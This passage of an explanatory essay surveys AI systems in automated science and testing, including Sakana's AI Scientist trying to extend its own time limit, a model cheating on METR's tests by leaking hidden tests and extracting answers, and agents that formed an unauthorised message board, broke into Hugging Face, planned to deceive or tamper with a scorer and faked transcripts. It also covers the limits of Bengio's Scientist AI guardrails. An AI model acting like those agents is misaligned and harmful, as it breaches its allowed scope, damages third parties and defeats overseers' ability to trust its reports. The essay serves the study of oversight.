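This seems a fair example of a novel answer, though a small one. Like Robin's second round of drugs, it depended on an earlier experiment, because the measurements that suggested aminoadipate didn't exist until the robots had tested glutamate.

### When software picks the research topic

People chose the topic in all of these projects. In June 2026, OpenAI and the start-up Molecule.one reported a project in which they left the topic partly open. They connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry software, which directs a laboratory that runs many reactions in very small volumes. The goal was to improve any one of several important classes of reaction.

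GPT-5.4 chose a version of Chan–Lam coupling, in which copper helps attach a ring of carbon atoms to a nitrogen atom. Chemists who develop drugs use this version but have struggled to make it work reliably. GPT-5.4 suggested adding TEMPO, a mild oxidant, to raise the yield and suppress a side reaction that destroys one of the ingredients.

Maria ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then tested 14 pairs of starting materials by hand on a larger scale. Yields improved for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight. These manual tests are arguably better evidence than the 10,080 automated reactions, because they would have exposed an effect that occurred only at Maria's tiny volumes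 or came from errors in its measurements.

GPT-5.4 chose the topic under human direction. OpenAI says people wrote the prompts used to steer the system and grade its proposals, then selected which proposals to test. The reaction with TEMPO was the most promising of these, so its success doesn't show how often GPT-5.4's ideas work.

A second project paired Maria with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and began on October 2, 2026. IT之家, relaying a report by TechCrunch, compares the researchers' role to that of a supervisor who asks a graduate student for an idea. The researchers did suggest looking for valuable new reagents that could make new kinds of reaction possible, and they wanted a "one-pot" method, which saves money by doing all the preparation and reactions in a single container.

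Within three days, the system had an idea and a detailed plan. It proposed joining two common building blocks, an amine and an aldehyde, through a nitrogen atom and then removing the nitrogen so that carbon bonds directly to carbon:

$$\mathrm{R{-}NH_2} + \mathrm{O{=}CH{-}R'} \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{R{-}NH{-}CH_2{-}R'} \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{R{-}CH_2{-}R'}$$

Here R and R′ stand for the rest of each molecule. The first arrow is a standard reaction. The second is much harder because it removes a single atom from the middle of a molecule and joins the two sides. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* lists the resulting preprint, written with Google DeepMind, as *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*.

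On October 12 Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, each with two different starting compounds. Chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots started two days later. Some of the intermediate products looked promising, but the nitrogen stayed where it was. Chemists analysed the products and found that this was because two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments were reacting with each other. Neither Gemini and Maria nor the chemists who had reviewed the plan had predicted this. During the project, Molecule.one published a post claiming that Maria predicts reaction outcomes up to three times more accurately than GPT-6 Astra. That may be true on average, but Maria's predictions were little help in this case.

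Running many experiments gave limited protection against error because nearly all of them contained the same two ingredients and so mostly repeated a single mistake. One experiment without the pair worked. If half of the experiments had used a different ingredient, the cause would probably have been visible in the data without further analysis of the products.

The chemists ran some checks and then asked Gemini and Maria to plan another round that replaced the troublesome ingredient and changed other conditions. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a final test of the whole one-pot method, six of seven reactions gave the intended product. By November 1 the team had shown that the method worked with a wide range of starting compounds.

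The system's success rate rose from one in 384 to 37 in 96 and then six in seven, partly because people diagnosed the fault and told the system what to replace. The increase therefore doesn't show how fast the system learned on its own. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* notes that the researchers also found the system had misread some of the papers it cited.

It is still hard for outsiders to judge how new the chemistry is. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* notes that most of the products do not appear in two large catalogues of drug-like compounds. That is a fairly weak test, because a minor change to a known molecule can also produce one that no catalogue lists. The claim that nobody had combined these steps in one pot before is stronger, but chemists will need time to check it.

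### Where the surprises were

| System | What was surprising | What limited its actions | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | A cheaper recipe for a known protein | Mixtures that the laboratory could prepare and measure | Set the goal |
| Chalmers system | Aminoadipate protects yeast from formic acid | A scope and safety limits that people set, and the robots' commands | Picked the amino acids, moved sample plates between machines, restocked supplies |
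| GPT-5.4 with Maria | TEMPO improves an unreliable reaction | Maria's laboratory, and human approval of each plan | Wrote prompts, selected proposals, corrected plans, repeated reactions by hand, wrote the paper |
| Gemini 4 with Maria | A one-pot way to join two building blocks | Maria's laboratory, and chemists' changes to the plan | Gave hints, adjusted the plan, found the incompatible ingredients, ran checks |

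In chemistry, the finding and the protocol are often the same thing. Gemini and Maria discovered a procedure, so both the protocol and the result were unforeseen. The procedure is still a novel answer, because the system delivered it as a written plan that chemists could read and change before any robot carried it out.

The reaction between the two ingredients was a different kind of surprise. It happened in the system's surroundings, but it hindered the goal, so it wasn't a means of reaching it. None of these reports describes a system that used its surroundings in an unforeseen way to get its result. The reports are only weak evidence that this never happens, because they come largely from the developers and from journalists they spoke to, and a company has more reason to announce a new reaction than a robot's unwanted behavior.

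People moved the Chalmers plates, a trivial task that any competent engineer could build a conveyor to do, but they also did important work, such as diagnosing why 383 experiments failed and deciding that one proposal deserved two weeks of laboratory time. If people are kept involved to catch unforeseen means, they need to see each plan before it runs and have enough time and knowledge to object. The chemists who adjusted the 384 experiments had that opportunity but missed the flaw.

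### Whether hypothesis and experiment have merged

Some researchers think the division between proposing an idea and testing it is disappearing, or should. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, argue that experiment planning and autonomous laboratories should be connected with the training of the language model in one system that learns from actual discoveries, rather than remain fixed stages. When a new material turned out to be useful, every part of the system that had contributed would receive some of the credit.

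Whether novel answers and novel means have already merged depends on the project. They come close in GPT-5's work on proteins. Each mixture is in effect a hypothesis that the mixture is cheap, and the recipe is nearly all there is to that hypothesis. The only way to test it is to make the mixture.

The Chalmers hypotheses, by contrast, were claims about how yeast works that a person could read and dispute before any laboratory work began. The system once proposed that proline would help yeast to resist formic acid. The robots had already measured this effect when they used proline for comparison in an earlier experiment. Those results were in the system's database and contradicted the hypothesis, so the system gave a further experiment low priority. A laboratory can avoid an experiment in this way only if the hypothesis exists separately from its test.

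Training a system on discoveries would bring novel answers and novel means closer together, and would change what the system selects for. Suppose A-Lab's developers had rewarded a model whenever the software reported a new compound. If the software mistook randomly scattered metal atoms for a regular pattern, the model would have learned to produce more such samples. Zhang, Li and their co-authors acknowledge the general problem, citing AI models that tampered with a clock function to fake their results on a software test. They still think a well-designed reward for validated, useful materials would be enough in principle. Whether it is enough in practice would depend on who validates the materials and how far the system can influence that validation.

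The opposing view is that none of this matters much for safety as long as the equipment can perform only a fixed set of actions, because a robot that can only pipette can do nothing else, however clever its hypotheses. Zhu and Cai observe that a laboratory system restricted to approved procedures, with interlocks that physically block unsafe operations, may be more trustworthy than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

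This view is mostly right about what the machines will do, but less reliable about what will happen as a result. Molecule.one's robots followed an ordinary procedure with ingredients that chemists had approved, yet two of the ingredients reacted in a way nobody expected. The reaction only spoiled some experiments, but other combinations can produce heat or toxic gas.

Layzell's equipment was fixed too, but his evolutionary search still produced circuits that worked as radios. A closed loop can go wrong in the same way if one instrument is used both to guide the search and to confirm its success. Repeating the reactions by hand, as the chemists did for GPT-5.4, helps because the second measurement doesn't share all the faults of the first.

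### Laboratories that could buy, hire or rebuild

All of this assumes a laboratory whose stock and equipment stay roughly the same. Let $A$ be the set of actions available to the system. In a fixed laboratory, $A$ is the same on every day of the project, so people can review it once. If some actions make others possible, then

$$A_{t+1} = A_t \cup N(a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action taken on day $t$ and $N(a_t)$ is whatever it adds. A review on the first day then covers only $A_1$. To keep the means foreseeable, somebody would have to review each addition before it took effect.

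**Ordering materials** is the mildest case. A laboratory with 200 ingredients has $200 \times 199 / 2 = 19{,}900$ possible pairs, which software could check against a table of known hazards. If the system could also order from a catalogue of 100,000 compounds, there would be about 5 billion pairs, most of them never tested together. The chemists overlooked one bad pair even when the laboratory's stock was limited. A sensible compromise would let the system request anything but require a person to approve each new substance. This would be slower, but it would keep the list of available substances short enough for people to read.

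**Hiring services** would involve other people. A system with a budget could pay an outside laboratory to make a compound or run a test that its own robots cannot. The outside laboratory's safety rules would offer some protection, but its staff would know only what the system told them, so the system's description of the job would affect whether they accepted it. If the developers rewarded completed jobs, a description that left out an awkward detail would score better than a frank one, for the same reason that the delivery firm's system chose the misleading summary. The system might also split a job that no supplier would accept whole into harmless-looking parts and send them to several suppliers. Of the three kinds of expansion, this one seems the most likely to produce novel means that work through people.

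**Altering equipment** would let a system change what it can do and what it can measure. The technical barriers are falling. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed its Model Hardware Standard, a common software layer through which AI agents could find and operate many kinds of programmable device. Zhu and Cai regard such a preview as evidence that an interface exists, but not that it works reliably, and add that a standard can make tools work together without making them safe to use.

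Connecting a new device is a limited change if people choose the device. A system that could also recalibrate or rebuild its instruments would control the measurements it uses to judge its own success. It might have good reasons to adjust them, since instruments drift and need correcting. The laboratory could tell corrections from distortions by keeping reference samples with known values and having people measure them on an instrument the system cannot access.

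Zhu and Cai propose widening a system's powers only as far as evidence shows that people can detect its failures and recover from them. By that standard, the three powers should be treated differently. People can usually cancel an order or refuse a delivery. A job at an outside laboratory is harder to stop once it has begun. A badly altered detector could be worse than either, because it may give plausible readings for weeks while the system bases successive rounds of hypotheses on them.

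## Software agents that reached a result by unforeseen means

People can list what a laboratory robot is able to do before they switch it on, but they can't do so for a software agent with a command line, the text window through which programmers give a computer instructions, because the agent can write new programs and run them. If the computer has a network connection, the agent may also reach other machines, each with its own programs, files and faults.

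A laboratory robot may have countless options, but they are all mixtures, while a software agent might take different kinds of action, such as reading a file, starting a second agent or changing the program that grades it. One action can also make others possible, as it would in a laboratory that could buy or rebuild its own equipment. For example, an agent may open a file that happens to contain a password, and people may learn only afterwards what further actions this allows.

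Zhu and Cai contrast open computer access with *typed tools*. A typed tool accepts only requests that name one operation and its details, such as "look up order 1184". The service behind it can check who is asking, reject malformed requests and keep a record. The delivery firm could have given its system a tool for reading orders but not one for cancelling them. Zhu and Cai also distinguish the model from its *harness*, the software that provides its instructions and tools and determines when it stops. The same model can behave very differently in another harness.

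### An automated researcher that tried to extend its deadline

Sakana AI, the company behind the flawed test of graphics routines, released a system called the AI Scientist in August 2024. People supplied a small working program in an area of machine learning. A language model then proposed ideas for experiments, searched for earlier papers on them, edited the program, ran it, plotted the results and wrote a paper. Another model reviewed the paper. Sakana estimated the cost at about $15 a paper.

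Sakana had set a time limit, and when one experiment ran over it, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. It could do this because the limit was a line of code in a file it could edit. This was a novel means, though a very mild one. In another run, the system changed a script so that the script kept starting itself until people stopped it. That was just a malfunction, since it didn't help the system reach a result. Sakana recommended running such systems in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment.

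A second version, in 2025, no longer needed the starting program. Sakana submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers accepted one, which Sakana withdrew as planned. Workshops accept papers more readily than the main conference.

Other trials suggest that one success in three was not unusually low. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine learning idea into a finished paper using models from 2025. Three failed. The fourth produced a paper on why a certain method for detecting misuse of chatbots doesn't work. A conference that required AI first authors accepted it, one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions.

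In one of the failures, an agent met the same obstacle as Sakana's system. It was supposed to combine two published methods, but its training run hit a limit with only 1% of the steps complete. The agent then swapped the design for a simpler, more familiar one that ran faster but no longer tested the idea. Sakana's system had kept its experiment and tried to change the limit instead. Anyone who checked only that the code ran and a paper came out would have missed both behaviors. Trehan and Chopra also found that their agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures.

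Gusev and Bernal Neira had more success in 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Their agents worked on optimisation theory and physical science, and the researchers found no major scientific error in the part of the output they had checked. They estimate that a full review would take months, so the quality of the rest is still unknown.

### A score that depended on what counted as cheating

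In June 2026, the non-profit METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its usual measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The calculation fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half.

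METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of $h$ depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts.

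| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% (three out of six) if they are left out. Its time horizon is therefore below, above or exactly 20 hours, respectively.

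Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated probably overstates its ability, because a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck will have its hardest cases dropped from the data. The exclusion also left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and says that the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the harness can change how often a model cheats.

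Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

The two examples of cheating differ in the quality of the answer they produce. A program written to satisfy leaked tests may pass them but fail on everything else. A program copied from the hidden source is a good answer, identical to what an honest expert might have delivered, so inspecting it could not reveal how the model got it. A customer who needed the program might be content with the copy if the licence allowed it, but METR wanted to know whether the model could write the program itself, and the copy doesn't show that.

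A Lean proof avoids this difficulty because its reader only wants to know whether the theorem is true. When the method matters, somebody has to specify which methods are allowed, and that is hard to do in advance. OpenAI notes that people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it difficult to decide during training which shortcuts to reward.

### The Hugging Face incident

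In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a test of 898 computer security tasks. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other route. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had turned off some of the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full ability.

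METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On July 8, some of them began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service, which became an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents joined it and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. From July 11, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into its live systems and obtained some private data. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

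The first explanation was that the agents were looking for the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. METR's later reading of the agents' transcripts, including the reasoning they wrote down before acting, led to a stranger account:

1. Many agents had tasks that could not be done with the specified weakness, and they began to look for ways to cheat.
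2. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it.
3. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym. From this they concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route.
4. They therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it or tamper with it. They thought that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier tests containing clues.

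OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any agent on the board could have submitted its flag and received full marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

METR's evidence about motives comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier found that 97 of them mentioned the scorer as a reason for joining, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The early account was therefore incomplete but not wrong. However, METR had no time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

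The agents mostly knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the target was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulative. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone.

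Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others, a goal nobody had set. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when they had a tool for it, and it believes the habit carried over to settings without one.

The belief about the scorer also gave the agents a reason to change their transcripts, since a scorer might read them to judge how the agents reached a result. The agents worked hard to fake them, and METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the false entries were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Checking how an agent reached its answer only works if the agent cannot write to the record.

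METR's account has its own limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. They relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR says this may have made its report too charitable or made the models' behaviour seem more impressive than it was.

### Bad test design or too much persistence

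Two explanations of the incident are common. One is that the permissions and the design of the test were at fault. The other is that a system that pursues an answer persistently enough will find means nobody foresaw, much as Bostrom warned about powerful searches. "Pursues" here means only that the system keeps trying new routes when the obvious ones fail, whether or not it feels anything.

There is plenty of evidence of bad design. OpenAI found that no model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

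$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Supervision was also weak. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. One internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. In June, staff who looked into an alert advised that the test could go on. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

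The harness also mattered. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the harness and instructions from its products, the agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

The evidence for persistence comes largely from training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, although the site offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself control of the machine and changed the time. Another agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got hold of the original and copied it. The training process rewarded both agents. Such behaviour became more common over the training that led to the research model. During the test, agents were more likely to join the board if their tasks were harder or they were allowed more reasoning.

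Similar behaviour has appeared outside OpenAI. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and cites an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute about unsanctioned behaviour during security tests.

The two explanations make different predictions.

| Change | If design is to blame | If persistence is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Every task can be solved as intended | Unforeseen means nearly disappear | They continue on tasks hard enough to stall an agent |
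| Developers close one forbidden route | The behaviour mostly stops | Agents look for another route |
| Agents get more time to reason | Little changes once the tasks are fair | Unforeseen means become more common |
| A more capable model takes the same test | The rate stays about the same | The model finds routes that earlier ones missed |

OpenAI made the second change by accident. After an outage on July 4, it closed a known route onto the internet and rebuilt the service that agents had been using for messages, which wiped an earlier message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 agents had a new board and another way onto the internet. This favours persistence, but not decisively, because the repair was incomplete and the research model had trained while the earlier board existed. The link with reasoning time also points towards persistence, but many of the tasks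 were impossible, so it can't show what would happen if all the tasks were fair.

Persistence seems the better explanation of why the agents tried other routes at all, since their instructions ruled these out and the agents acknowledged this in their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had also cheated in METR's June evaluation, on quite different tasks. Permissions and supervision explain how far the agents got, since the same tendency in a sealed environment would have produced some failed attempts and a strange transcript.

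This affects how much comfort to take from the hundredfold reduction. If each of $n$ agents independently has a probability $p$ of starting something like the message board, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that $p$ is 1 in 20 and better instructions reduce it to 1 in 2,000. Among 20,000 agents, about ten would still try, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 20,000. One agent's message was enough to start the main board, and others soon found it. A large reduction per agent is valuable to a customer who runs one agent at a time, but it gives much less protection to a developer who runs tens of thousands that share a service.

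Later tests of the two explanations will also be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But a future model that cheats much less often in tests may have either stopped cheating or learned to avoid detection. METR says that outside testing before release cannot establish which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

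OpenAI is working on both causes. After the incident, it paused some of its training, then tightened its sandboxes and monitoring. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and rewarding them for correctly identifying broken tasks. This gives an agent an honest option when it can't complete a task, but a model could also learn to call hard tasks broken to collect the reward. To prevent that, someone has to know which tasks are impossible.

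According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks, or about 270 to 360, cannot be done with the specified weakness. But models had at some time submitted a correct flag for all but 198 tasks. If the creators are right, OpenAI's scorer had accepted flags that agents obtained by another route on at least 70 tasks.

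## Systems designed to explain without acting

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a goal, and their tools let them do far more than their task required. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has proposed *Scientist AI*, a design for highly intelligent systems with no goals and almost no tools. Such a system would explain the world and estimate what is likely to happen, and people or separate programs would decide what to do.

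Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide the system into two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, stated as causes and effects. An *inference machine* then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be true by averaging over the theories. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and takes few words to state:

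$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\, 2^{-L(T)}$$

Here $T$ is a theory, $D$ is the data, and $L(T)$ is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. Suppose theory A makes the data 5,000 times as probable as theory B does, but takes 10 more bits to state. The extra length divides A's weight by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, leaving A with about 4.9 times the weight of B. If there are no other theories, A has a probability of about 83% and B about 17%. If A gives a patient a 90% chance of recovery and B gives 20%, the system reports the weighted average, about 78%.

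A system like this would report its uncertainty instead of giving one confident answer. Given only records of the biologist's two genes, it would tell her that "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" were equally likely. It could also find the experiment for which the two theories' predictions differ most, though somebody would still have to run it. Bengio and his co-authors argue that, because such a system could choose experiments, scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained to pursue goals.

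### Three parts of agency

The 2025 paper divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost entirely paralysed, may be very intelligent but have practically no affordances. *Intelligence* covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

The remaining pillar, *goal-directedness*, matters most to the design. A goal-directed system favours one outcome over another without any basis in the evidence. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier, which sorts things into categories, is not goal-directed if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it acquires a preference if its developers give one category double weight.

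Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one would prevent most such failures. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals, and its only affordance is computing probabilities. They limit both goals and affordances in case one of the limits fails.

The second limit is a weaker backup than it seems, because a system that can only answer questions still affects whoever reads its answers. The paper acknowledges this in its discussion of AI systems confined to a sealed computer. If a Scientist AI did acquire a goal, it could pursue that goal by influencing its readers.

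### How the training is supposed to keep goals out

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is developing the design. In 2026 LawZero published a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system would be acceptably safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the part of the design that answers questions, called the Predictor.

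They would begin by labelling the training data, a process they call *contextualisation*. A sentence from a website would enter the data as a claim made by a particular source on a particular date. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would enter as facts. For example, the data might record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The Predictor would then estimate separately whether this is true, and could find it almost certainly false. Similarly, it would treat a story about a machine that resists being switched off as evidence about what people write, rather than as an example to copy.

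Training must also have a property called *consequence invariance*, which means that nothing in it may reward or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have once people use them. The developers fix the data before training starts, and they may not choose between versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release. The Predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own answers.

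The formal definition relies on symmetry, and one of the paper's examples shows what the definition rules out and what it misses. A counter moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability, so every such announcement is accurate. A Predictor could steer the counter to position 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter was left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it was right of 10.

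A consequence-invariant Predictor could not do this. The two halves of the line are mirror images, so if it pushes the counter right at position 5, it must push left at position −5. But a Predictor that always pushes the counter towards 0 treats both halves alike, so it satisfies the definition. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world contains, which the paper leaves open.

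A *guardrail* of ordinary code around the Predictor controls whether each answer is released. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer, compared with saying nothing, would raise the risk of a harm that people have specified in advance. Risk is measured in *log-odds*, which for an event of probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer.

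### What the safety case proves

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The guardrail would offer limited protection, because it relies on the same Predictor's estimates of harm. The paper's main theorem limits how likely this is:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Suppose all the Predictors that training could start from are sorted into narrow bands, each with about the same overall error. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and $C$ limits how many times larger training can make that share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If $C$ were a trillion, the theorem would give only the trivial bound of 1.

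The proof takes a few lines because it only averages over the bands. It is harder to show that $R$ and $C$ are small, and the paper gives arguments for this but no proof.

The argument about $R$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor screens a chatbot's replies, and the harm is severe damage to the mental health of 100 users. To let this happen, it might have to pass 100 harmful replies to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any particular one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

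$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful here, as it was for reviewers checking plans, because the same neural network judges all 10,000 replies. If it had learned to underrate the harm in anything written in a warm, reassuring tone, that one fault could produce most of the errors. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous Predictors could be much less rare if the harmful errors lie in directions in which Predictors vary easily.

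The design partly addresses this problem, because training must include a reasonable share of questions about the specified harm. A fault of this kind would therefore raise the Predictor's error, but whether training would then remove the fault is an empirical question.

The argument about $C$ depends on consequence invariance. Training that does not reward Predictors for causing harm does not directly select for harmful ones. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that training does reward.

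The safety case also assumes that nobody has rigged the data and that a Predictor that drew exactly the right conclusions from it would be safe behind the guardrail. It does not cover errors caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or agents built on top of Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a public summary, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of training, but a guardrail that withholds accurate answers still makes the system less useful.

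LawZero has far fewer practical results. The safety case lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished method for it, and proposes tests without reporting results. Researchers could, for instance, train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar overall error. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, though the claim could still be false if they found none.

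The research that LawZero lists includes no trained Scientist AI. One experiment used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence by masking part of that activity or adding noise to it. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods use the same kind of masking, so a model might be able to detect when it is in training. Its good behaviour in training would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

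### From rating moves to playing them

A program that estimates each legal chess move's chance of winning is a classifier and has no goal of its own. If someone adds a loop that plays the move with the highest estimate, the program becomes a chess player. Karnofsky's tool became an agent just as easily when he changed "report" to "execute".

Suppose three moves have estimated winning chances of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.61. The loop plays the last of these. If a programmer changes "highest" to "lowest", the loop plays the first, the move with the lowest estimated chance of winning, though the classifier has not changed. The goal is therefore in a line of the loop that anyone can read, whereas a network trained to win has no such line. This is the main reply to the objection. Under the safety case, a system built around the Predictor may be an agent, but any agency it has must be in explicit code that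 people can audit.

Users can also bring back selection by effects when they ask what to do. If the delivery firm asks how much each of a million plans would shorten its routes and then adopts the plan with the best estimate, it has selected that plan by its predicted effects. The plan may well involve cancelling orders, even though the Predictor answered honestly, because the firm didn't ask how the plans would affect its customers.

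LawZero's remedy is to have the guardrail check for harm as well, but a search through many plans weakens the argument for trusting the guardrail. The theorem relies on harmful errors being rare when nothing is searching for them. A search can find them, much as the Doom controller found a trick that worked only in the imitation of the game. If the guardrail wrongly passed one harmful plan in 100,000, it would stop almost any single harmful plan, but an agent that submitted a million harmful plans would get about ten through.

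The safety case does not cover queries designed to exploit the Predictor's errors. The 2025 paper recognises part of the problem and says that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses a case in which an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and other code compares these with fixed limits. *AI Safety* suggests adding other checks that are partly independent of the Predictor. These would help most if their errors differed from the Predictor's.

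The 2025 paper explains that somebody could also turn the Predictor into an agent on purpose, by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, and telling it what happened. An accurate Predictor would be very useful for this. LawZero could program its guardrail to refuse such requests, but someone with a copy of the Predictor could remove the guardrail. Companies have commercial reasons to build agents. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone cannot prevent such uses, and that laws and international treaties are needed too.

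### A forecast that ruins a bank

A system that only makes forecasts can still gain by changing the world, if its forecasts affect what they predict. Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the announced risk of failure is below 0.3, and the bank then fails with probability 0.05. If the announced risk is 0.3 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.98.

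Developers often grade forecasts by the *log score*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. If the system announces a risk of $q$ and the bank then fails with probability $p(q)$, the expected score is

$$S(q) = p(q)\ln q + \bigl(1-p(q)\bigr)\ln\bigl(1-q\bigr)$$

| Announced risk | Actual risk after the announcement | Expected log score |
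|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | −0.69 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.10 |

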